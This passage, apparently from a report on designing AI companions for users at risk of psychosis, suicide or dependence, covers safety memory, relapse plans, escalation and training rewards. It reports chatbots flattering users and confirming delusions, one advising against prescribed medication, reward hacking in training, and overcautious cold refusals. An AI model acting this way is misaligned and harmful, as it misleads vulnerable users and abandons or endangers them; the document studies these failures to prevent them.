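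Theo's interest in Nina's other relationships works best when it is specific. "You should see more people" is easy to ignore, while "Did your cousin get the job?" may prompt her to call and find out. When she complains about a friend, Theo shouldn't automatically take her side, as one companion did when it told a user that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. He could ask what the friend might have meant and help Nina write to the friend. If she has no one to write to, he could suggest starting with a weekly class or volunteer shift where she would see the same people each time.

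To cut down, Nina could choose a time to stop, such as one o'clock this week and half past twelve the next, and decide what she'll do instead. If she comes back at half past one, Theo can say, "It's past the time you picked. Has something happened, or is it just hard to stop tonight?" If something has happened, they should talk about it. If not, he can remind her of the radio program she planned to listen to and say goodnight.

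No trial has tested a schedule like this for AI companions. The case for it is that sudden, imposed changes have caused much distress and that people seem to cope better with endings they choose. Nina may prefer to stop all at once, and that is her decision too. Theo should then tell her how to save any chats she wants to keep, say goodbye once, and not try to change her mind.

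## Escalation: what to remember between sessions and when to involve someone else

Nina told Theo that she wanted help. Many users never say so directly, or they mention their troubles in pieces. A user might mention a short night on Monday, a quarrel with a sister the next week, and stopping medication ten days after that. Each message looks ordinary on its own. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users and found that the chatbots often miss warning signs spread over several messages. Companion apps tended to do worse than general assistants and rarely offered crisis resources unless the user prompted them.

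A companion with no memory between sessions can't connect signs that appear weeks apart. But ordinary memory can make things worse by storing a delusion as fact, like the note about a brother poisoning his sister's food. Morrin wants safety tests to check whether a chatbot recalls something from memory, endorses it and then escalates.

### Two notes about the same user

Memory used for personalization makes the companion better company and can reasonably last for years. Memory kept for safety has the narrower purpose of letting later replies take earlier danger into account.

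Owen, an invented user, is a 34-year-old sound engineer with bipolar disorder who has had two manic episodes with delusions. Over nine days in March he tells his AI companion about his new album, his sleep and his sister Beth. The software could store either of the following notes.

| Purpose | Sample note |
|---|---|
| Personalizing | "Owen is recording an album that will wake people up. Radio stations are sending him signals about it. His sister Beth is trying to stop him." |
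| Safety | "March 3–11: Owen reported about three hours' sleep on five nights. On March 9 he said he had stopped his lithium. He believes radio stations are signaling to him; nothing else he has said supports this. Beth wants him to see his doctor. Asked on March 11, he said he had no thoughts of suicide or of hurting anyone. Delete on April 11 unless new signs appear." |

The personalizing note would lead the companion to ask in April what the radio stations have been saying. It also presents a worried sister as an opponent. A better version would keep the album and Beth's name and leave out the signals. The safety note gives dates, separates what Owen believes from what he did, and records both what he admitted and what he denied.

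The safety note is also much more sensitive, since it amounts to a short medical record. Owen should be able to read it and add corrections, because someone who already fears surveillance would have real evidence for that fear if he discovered a hidden file about himself.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has built something close to the safety note. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. They aren't meant for personalization. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

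OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier context, and reported these improvements in how often it gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model) | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting points. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests were also deliberately difficult simulations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails with real users.

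In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect every later conversation that draws on it. If a user quotes a song lyric about dying and the summary records it as a suicidal statement, ChatGPT may treat an innocent question about medication as a threat. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

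The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion, grief or dependence. Owen has denied any thought of suicide or violence, so his nine days of worsening sleep and growing conviction probably wouldn't produce one. Neither would Maureen's months on the sofa or Nina's late mornings. OpenAI says it may try similar methods in other high-risk areas, but its examples are biology and cybersecurity.

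Starting with suicide and violence makes sense, since the danger is grave and logging someone's unusual beliefs would be more intrusive. But a companion needs another way to notice a relapse like Owen's, and the most promising is to ask him in advance.

### A plan written while well

In *Delusions by design?* (2025), the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues propose that people with psychotic disorders prepare their AI for a possible relapse. They suggest personal instructions, regular check-ins, advance statements (wishes recorded while well, for use when ill) and agreed safeguards for escalation. Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025) describes the resulting "digital safety plan", which the patient writes, ideally with a clinician. The plan lists themes from past delusions and early warning signs, and gives the AI permission to step in gently if they return.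 It can also include an "anchoring message" from the patient to their future self.

Suppose Owen writes his in January with Carol, his community nurse:

1. "When I'm ill, I think radio stations are signaling to me and that my music will change the world."
2. "My warning signs are sleeping under five hours three nights running, stopping my lithium, and deciding Beth is against me. Being excited about an album isn't one."
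3. "Every Sunday, ask how I've slept and whether I've taken my tablets."
4. "If you see two signs, tell me which ones. Stop discussing what the album means, show me my message and ask me to call Carol."
5. "If I haven't called her by the next evening, tell me you're going to contact Beth. Then send her this: 'Owen asked me to say it's time to check in.' Don't send her our chats."
6. "If I cancel this plan, cancel it, but send Carol one line to say that I have."

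His anchoring message reads: "You were this sure in 2023, and you were in the hospital nine days later. Take tonight's tablet and ring Carol."

Many musicians are excited about their albums and sleep badly before a deadline, and the companion can't know on its own what this looks like when Owen is ill. The plan solves this by drawing on what Owen, Carol and Beth know. Carol and Beth have both agreed to their roles. Olisaeloka and colleagues likewise recommend involving families in safety planning and teaching them the early signs.

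Morrin and his colleagues called for urgent trials of these tools, so the best evidence comes from their paper equivalent, psychiatric advance directives, in which people state how they want to be treated in a future crisis. Research cited in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, found that advance directives significantly reduce involuntary hospital admissions. But the clinicians who carry them out can examine the patient, while a companion has only Owen's messages, which he can stop sending.

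Some plans may have to restrict the chatbot itself. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had slept about five hours in six nights after taking several drugs. ChatGPT encouraged his belief in a spiritual awakening and advised against the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it. His hospital care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and he later agreed to keep the restriction at home. He recovered, but treatment, sleep and time away from drugs could explain his recovery without the restriction. Owen could add a similar line to his plan, asking the companion to give only a few practical replies until Carol says he is well.

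### If Owen cancels the plan while ill

On March 12 the companion points out two warning signs. Owen replies, "Delete the plan. I wrote it before I understood any of this."

In psychiatry, a plan that would still apply after this message is called a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. It instructs clinicians to overrule the person's refusal of treatment during a future episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it, and that a member of the treatment team also signs it.

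Many people who might use such directives want them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder who had explained their views. Of these, 82% endorsed the idea, and most of the supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. The man whom Shah and Morrin treated described this distortion afterward: "I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". But 12% of the survey respondents rejected the idea, and 40% of those said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. Only about 6% of the people who received the survey completed it, so the true level of support is uncertain.

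The main difficulty is timing, because a directive does the most good early in an episode, when the person may still be able to make their own decisions. A companion can't assess that ability face to face as a clinician can, and disagreement isn't proof that someone has lost it. Shah and Morrin's patient later refused his antipsychotic again, and this time his doctors judged that he was entitled to. His symptoms resolved without it. Few countries provide for self-binding directives in law. The Netherlands has done so since 2008, but a Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few people complete one.

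Because of Owen's sixth instruction, the companion doesn't need to judge his state of mind. It cancels the plan, as he asks, and writes: "I've cancelled it. In January you asked me to tell Carol if you did, so I'm sending her one line saying only that. How much did you sleep last night?" Carol makes an unnecessary phone call if Owen is well and was only tired of the Sunday questions, but if he is ill, she learns of it days or weeks earlier than she otherwise might.

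The message goes to Carol because Owen might have a real reason to cut Beth off, and the companion can't tell a real reason from a delusional one. Sending it still overrides what he wants that night, and he may be furious and move to another app. Some users will prefer a stricter plan that stays in force for three days after they cancel it. A developer could offer that option, but the milder version is a better default because the software can't assess anyone.

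Either way, cancelling the plan doesn't oblige the companion to start agreeing about the radio.

### From a question to a phone call

Most users will never write a plan, so a companion also needs steps that work without one.

| Step | When to use it | What the companion might say |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A change in sleep, mood, certainty or contact with others | "That's the fourth short night you've mentioned. What's keeping you up?" |
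| Suggest a person | The change lasts, or daily life begins to suffer | "Who would notice if you weren't yourself? Could you call them today?" |
| Give crisis resources | Thoughts of suicide or violence, or the user can't stay safe | "Are you thinking of killing yourself? You can call or text 988 now, and I'll stay here while you do." |
| Notify a trusted contact | Serious danger, and the user has agreed to this in advance | "I'm worried enough that your sister may get a message asking her to check on you. Would you like to write to her first?" |

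A companion shouldn't work through these in order if the danger is already clear. Someone who has taken an overdose needs the emergency number in the first line of the reply, and it has to be the right number for their country. One study that Zuromski and colleagues review tested 29 chatbots and found that most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate details.

The companion should also keep talking after each step. Many chatbots respond to suicidal messages with an abrupt refusal, which Morrin compares to a therapist getting up and walking out. Research on crisis lines suggests that unplanned disconnections can interrupt a person's recovery. Nobody has shown that chatbot refusals do the same harm, but there is little reason to risk it.

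OpenAI began offering the last step in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no chat details. The user can remove the contact at any time, even during a crisis.

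The design respects the user's choice and privacy, but it only helps people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT hadn't told the reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told either. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said voice mode didn't yet support the feature and that adoption was "good", but gave no numbers.

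It would be better to let users name a trusted contact when they sign up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, told NPR that people with suicidal thoughts had asked for a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Lockman, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a chatbot's suggestion could overcome that belief.

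### Whether people follow a referral

The little evidence available suggests that most users don't act on a chatbot's suggestion to seek help elsewhere. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Many did so because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. For them, "please reach out to someone you trust" recommends what they opened the app to avoid. Zuromski and colleagues cite qualitative research in which no adult reported using a crisis line after a chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. Companies can see how often users click on crisis line links, but outside researchers can't.

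An experiment with a simpler program had a similar result. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues spent two weeks following 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. When someone reported even slight suicidal intent, the program offered crisis services and tried to address their reasons for not using them. It did this 221 times for 36 people. They responded 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterward. The most common reasons were that they thought it wouldn't help, wanted to cope alone or felt it would take too much time or effort.

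That result is less discouraging than it sounds. The program responded to any intent above 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, so many of these people may not have needed a crisis line that day. An earlier, much larger trial, which offered similar help only once, was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services.

A companion can therefore do more than repeat the number. It can ask "What worries you about calling?" and answer that worry, offer a text line to someone who hates the phone, or help write a two-line message to a friend. The next day it should ask whether the user got through. Zuromski and colleagues also want researchers to test a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user to a human counselor. They work for Crisis Text Line, a natural partner for such a service, but the idea still deserves a trial.

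### What a false alarm costs

False alarms inflate OpenAI's estimates of illness, but they matter more when a company acts on each one. Suppose a companion's software checks a million users for psychosis or mania in one week, and 0.07% of them are ill, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. Suppose also, generously, that the software flags 95% of the users who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of those who aren't (its specificity).

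| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (700 people) | 665 | 35 |
| Not ill (999,300 people) | 9,993 | 989,307 |

Of the 10,658 people flagged, 665 (about 6%) are ill, so there are 15 false alarms for every true case. At 800 million users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week and miss 28,000 who are ill. If a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the company would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers.

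Whether 15 false alarms for each real case are too many depends on what the companion does next. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if helping one ill person does more than 15 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Asking about sleep easily meets that standard, since a healthy user can answer and move on. Telling someone's sister that he may be psychotic usually doesn't, because 15 other families would receive the same message about someone who is well, and the companion couldn't take those messages back.

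*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 58 people with psychosis in the UK about a planned system that would alert clinicians to a relapse. Participants feared that a false alarm could put them in the hospital or on too much medication, and one compared repeated errors to "the boy who cried wolf". They wanted a person to check each alert, and they wanted to choose who would see it. Many also saw benefits, such as getting help sooner.

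Losing a user's trust can also make the detector less accurate. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people who expect someone to intervene may underreport suicidal thoughts or stop answering, although the evidence for this is mixed. If a user hides his symptoms after one bad experience, the detector will miss him the next time.

A second check reduces the false alarms but misses more people who are ill. Suppose the companion asks the flagged users a few questions, and the answers correctly identify 90% of those who are ill and clear 95% of those who aren't. That leaves about 599 true cases and 500 false alarms, so more than half of the flags are correct, but the number of ill people missed rises from 35 to about 101. The gain also depends on the questions providing new information. A second model that rereads the same transcript will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

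These numbers are a reason to ask early and often, and to involve other people only when the user has consented in advance, a human has reviewed the case and the danger is serious. A much higher rate of false alarms is acceptable when a life may be at risk, so it makes sense to notify a contact about suicidal plans but not about an odd theory of physics.

They also strengthen the case for plans like Owen's. About half of people relapse within three years of a first psychotic episode, according to research that Eisner and colleagues cite. If 2% of the users who had written a plan were relapsing in a given week, 66% of the same detector's flags would be correct, instead of 6%. Those users would also have already chosen what should happen next. But the man in Shah and Morrin's report had no psychiatric history, so he had no reason to write a plan. For someone like him, the companion's best chance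 is to ask about sleep on the second bad night and bring his partner into the conversation before the sixth bad night.

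## Training a companion for long-term wellbeing

A companion will ask about a user's second bad night only if its training makes such a reply likely. Most training rewards replies that please the user now, largely because immediate satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure.

A developer starts with a model that predicts text and trains it to imitate good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rated replies become more likely. Much of the score usually comes from a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one they would like better.

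Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training on human ratings works well when people can judge a reply on the spot, as with code that either runs or doesn't. Advice about a marriage is different, because the rater never learns what happened to the marriage. Even a slight preference for agreeable replies over frank ones can do damage, because training steadily moves the model toward agreement.

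### One reply or eleven sessions

The usual objective is the average score of a single reply:

$$J_{\text{reply}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(c, a)\,]$$

Here $c$ is the text in the context window, $a$ is the reply, $r$ is its rating, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many conversations. An objective for a companion could instead add up the reply's effects on the user today and in $K$ later sessions:

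$$J_{\text{long}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^{k}\, w_k\right]$$

The effect on the user's wellbeing in session $k$ is $w_k$, where session 0 is today. The number $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much each later session counts.

Suppose a man writes that his coworkers stop talking when he walks in, so they must be plotting to get him fired. The companion could agree, or it could say that this sounds lonely but that it can't tell from a silence what they were talking about. With invented scores, and every session counting equally ($\gamma = 1$), the two replies compare like this:

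| Reply | Today | Each of ten later sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Honest | 0.4 | +0.1 | 1.4 |

The single-reply objective favors agreement, while the long-term objective favors honesty. But the totals for agreement and honesty are still equal, at 0.6 each, after two later sessions, so a developer who looked only one session ahead would also train the companion to agree. A developer who looked ten sessions ahead would do the same if they set gamma below about 0.67.

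Scoring a companion over a longer period doesn't help if the score is still the user's approval. If the man rates the agreeable companion 1.0 in all eleven sessions and the honest one 0.4, the agreeable companion scores 11 in total and the honest one 4.4. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a feed. Designers moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back. A companion trained on the same measure could learn to plead with users to stay when they say goodbye.

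### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user approval helped make a model more sycophantic. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

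Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the update.

By Sunday the sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

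The user trial couldn't have caught the problem because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the replies. OpenAI thinks each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings alone caused it. OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. That possibility matters more for a companion than for a search tool, because memory is much of a companion's appeal.

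### What a thumbs-up measures

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations suggests when user ratings will mislead. To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had chosen to rate. Users tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them, except when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted.

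Regret probably explains the exception. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote came back to say things like "it wasn't me", while most who had acted on a false belief went on believing it. Training on user ratings may therefore teach a model to write fewer messages that users regret, such as breakup texts, but it will tend to reward the model for confirming false beliefs, such as that the neighbors are spies. Even when users do regret a message, the developer learns of it only if they return to the same conversation and say so.

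These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because each covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a preference model shares the users' bias. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A standard Anthropic preference model then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of these answers. The rate of disempowering replies among its picks hardly changed as the groups grew, which suggests that the model neither favored nor penalized them much. This is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means that training with this preference model would do little to remove the problem.

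One remedy is to ask users to rate the advice again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's advice immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations got a second rating. When their trust in the advice changed, it usually fell. With eight participants, this is only a hint. The method is also harder to apply to a companion, because there is no event like a confirmation email to show when a month of reassurance has gone wrong.

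### OpenAI's retraining in October 2025

Developers can also have experts, rather than users, judge a companion's replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives an example of a reply that needed to change. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The user would probably enjoy that conversation.

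The retraining that OpenAI released that October went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to sensitive conversations. They describe warning signs and what good and bad replies look like, and outside mental health experts reviewed them.
2. Clinicians wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health. More than 170 clinicians helped with some part of the project.
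3. OpenAI trained the model further to follow the guides. It also changed the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break.
4. Automated graders and clinicians scored the new model's replies, and OpenAI estimated how often it still went wrong in real use.

This kind of training can still score one reply at a time, but the scoring guides contain experts' expectations about the long run, such as the risk that a user will drop their friends if the chatbot welcomes being preferred to them. Anderson and colleagues consider such markers of good behavior the easiest way to bring long-term effects into training, though researchers still have to check that the markers predict how people fare.

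The results depend heavily on who was judging:

| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that passed automated grading | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 92%, up from 27% | 97%, up from 50% |
| Undesired replies, as judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Undesired replies in real use (estimate) | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |

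The first two rows are easier to compare in the same units. If passes rose from 27% to 92%, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians saw a drop of 39%.

The different starting points probably don't explain this gap. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so comparing the October model with GPT-4o should have made it look even better.

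The choice of test conversations explains more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the automated tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, which made a low starting score likely. It lists the same scores (0.273 and 0.926) under the label "not_unsafe", so a reply passed if it contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. A dull or evasive reply can pass that test, while the clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable. The automated grader also applied the company's own rules, which were much like the ones the model had just learned.

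The disagreement among clinicians described earlier would also shrink the drop they measured. Suppose bad replies really fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, but clinicians also objected to one in five good replies. They would then count 52% of replies as bad before and 28% after, a drop of only 46%.

The clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to how much users benefited, since a reply can avoid forbidden content and still not help someone in distress. But OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure, so outsiders can't tell how many undesired replies remained.

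### Anthropic's training on relationship advice

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automated classifier to find where Claude was sycophantic in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on Claude's responses about relationships because many more people ask about them.

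Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships than in others. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore invented relationship conversations in which the user criticizes Claude's first answer or gives many details that all favor one side. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

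The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and the rate also fell across all personal guidance. Anthropic tested the model by replaying real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In one, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

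The spread to other topics is the most useful result for companions, because developers cannot write practice conversations for every possible delusion. Holding a position kindly while someone argues may be a skill that carries over. However, Anthropic says too much else changed between the two models to tell how much the new training contributed. The graders and the model also came from the same family, so they may share blind spots. Standing firm about a boyfriend's texts is also easier than correcting a belief that the companion has endorsed for months.

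### Giving the model a running score

Developers can also send the model a warning with each message, without changing the model itself. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *AI Psychosis* (2026). They had a language model imitate 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. Each simulated user talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 and with two smaller models. Another program scored every message from 0 to 1 for how delusional its language seemed.

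In ordinary conversations with GPT-5, the users' score rose by about 0.021 per turn. When the software added the latest score to GPT-5's prompt before each reply, the score fell by 0.019 per turn. The smaller models showed a similar reversal. When given the score, the models elaborated less on the user's ideas and more often asked for clarification or offered support without agreeing.

This takes little compute and no retraining, but the score measures language rather than belief. The scoring program learned by comparing posts from the mental health forums with posts from ordinary ones, including a cooking forum. A companion could therefore lower the score by changing the subject to cooking, an evasion that patients notice and resent. The score also reflects only the latest message. Someone who has had a delusion for months still writes many ordinary messages, so an average over several weeks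 would probably be more useful.

### Rewards that look further ahead

Other researchers have tried to put later effects into the reward. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and scores the reply by how those continuations turn out. *UserRL* (2025) describes reward-to-go, which credits each turn with the discounted rewards of the turns that follow. Reward-to-go is close to the long formula above, but it counts rewards only until the conversation ends.

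Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, applied the idea to emotional support. Their simulated user has an emotional state and a cognitive one, roughly how upset the person is and how they are thinking about the problem. After each reply, the software plays the conversation forward by up to three turns and measures the change in both:

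$$\text{reward} = w_{\text{emo}} \times \text{emotional change} + w_{\text{cog}} \times \text{cognitive change}$$

The weights on comfort and help with thinking add up to 1 and shift during the conversation. Comfort gets more weight when the user is very agitated, and help with thinking gets more when they are only moderately agitated. If a reply improves the user's comfort but worsens their understanding, or the reverse, the weights become equal, so that a gain in comfort can't easily hide a loss of understanding.

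The trained model scored 79.1 on the simulator's scale, which averages the two kinds of improvement, compared with 66.9 for the best competing method and 58.9 for the untrained model. But on a separate five-point rating of the replies' overall quality, the trained model scored 2.74 and its closest competitor 2.70. The model may have learned to raise the simulator's scores more than to give better support. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns, so the "long-term" effects were measured over only a few minutes.

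*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) is closer to what a companion does. Its simulated users return for several sessions, and training rewards the model for writing memory notes that improve later sessions. But the sessions involve shared tasks, and success means finishing them with less effort from the user. The simulated users' preferences also don't change, while a widow in her second year of grief may want something different from what she wanted in the first week.

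Better simulated users might help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one that produces private thoughts as well as messages, and the researchers turn those thoughts into coaching notes for the model in training. A companion could learn a lot from a thought like "It's humoring me," which a real user might never type. But the thought is still a model's prediction, and a simulator trained mostly on ordinary conversations will be least accurate for people who are psychotic or newly bereaved.

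Training on longer conversations doesn't fix a bad reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model talked with a simulated user and was rewarded with the average score of its replies. It exploited the same weaknesses in the scoring as it had when trained on single replies.

### What the reward should measure

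All of these methods need a score for how well the user is doing, and there is no agreed way to get one. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for comparing groups in a study. As a training reward, a questionnaire could give badly wrong scores for users like Owen and Maureen. Owen would probably report the best week of his life just before his mania put him in the hospital. Maureen might report that her first night back in the bedroom was her worst in months, even if it was the start of her recovery.

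More specific measures would be safer, such as how certain Owen is about the radio stations, how long he sleeps, or whether Maureen has been back to choir. Even these involve a judgment about what a good life is. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of wellbeing differ between cultures, and that developers would have to say whose standard they are using.

Suppose a developer settled on a measure and asked users about it three months later. If Maureen had exchanged 2,000 messages with her companion by then, the developer would have only one answer from her to judge all the companion's replies by, and her sister's visits might have affected that answer more than any reply did. Some users wouldn't answer, perhaps because they had recovered and deleted the app or because they were too ill to reply. Follow-ups also collect sensitive information, so Anderson and colleagues want them to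 be voluntary and minimal.

They suggest two ways to use the answers that do come in. A developer could train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as the reward. Or people could compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret. The first is cheaper, but the companion might learn to raise the predictions without improving the outcomes. For now, delayed outcomes seem better suited to checking the experts' guides than to training a companion directly.

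### Honest without turning cold

Training can also make a model too cautious. If it only penalizes bad replies, the model's safest strategy is to say little, recommend a doctor and move on. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. In Kirk's trial, the coldest chatbot left the most people feeling worse after a goodbye.

They propose letting users choose how the assistant behaves. It could offer to follow instructions, think a problem through with the user, or challenge them as a coach, and the user could overrule it or switch at any time. This answers the charge of paternalism well when the question is how hard to push someone about a career change. It works less well for delusion, since a man who believes his coworkers are plotting against him is unlikely to choose the coach, or to keep it once it doubts him. He can reasonably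 choose how blunt the companion is, but no setting should make it agree that there is a plot.

Training examples can keep a companion from becoming cold. Developers should include many conversations in which the warm, agreeable reply is also the correct one, and penalize hedging in them. For example, the companion should say yes when a widow asks, two weeks after the funeral, whether it's normal to hear her husband's key in the door.

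## Auditing behavior over many sessions

A developer who has trained a companion for long-term use still has to find out how it behaves after months of conversations. Researchers and companies mostly test this in four ways.

| Design | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | The model answers one message with no history. | Whether it responds well to an open sign of illness | Anything that builds up during a conversation |
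| Simulated users | A script or another model plays the user. | How replies change as the user gets worse | Whether real people would write or react that way |
| Replay tests | The model continues an existing conversation. | Whether it goes along with a conversation that has already gone wrong | What would have happened next |
| Monitoring | Software or staff check real conversations. | How often problems appear in the actual product | What caused them, and anything users don't mention |

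### Single prompts

*ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) describes a test in which Shen and colleagues sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and language. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto, a paid version.

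These figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that bad replies were 43 times as common. If 2% of replies to neutral messages fell short, the free version's ratio would imply that about 47% of replies to psychotic messages did, and GPT-5 Auto's would imply about 16%. The comparison with neutral messages rules out the possibility that ChatGPT was writing poor replies to everyone.

A good score on single prompts says little about longer conversations. In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported how often three Claude models responded appropriately in conversations about suicide and self-harm:

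| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The models score within two points of each other on single messages. A developer who ran only that test would have thought Opus 4.1 was almost as safe as its successors, although it handled barely half of the longer conversations well. Common Sense Media (2025) found the same pattern in chatbots that teenagers use for mental health support.

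### Simulated users

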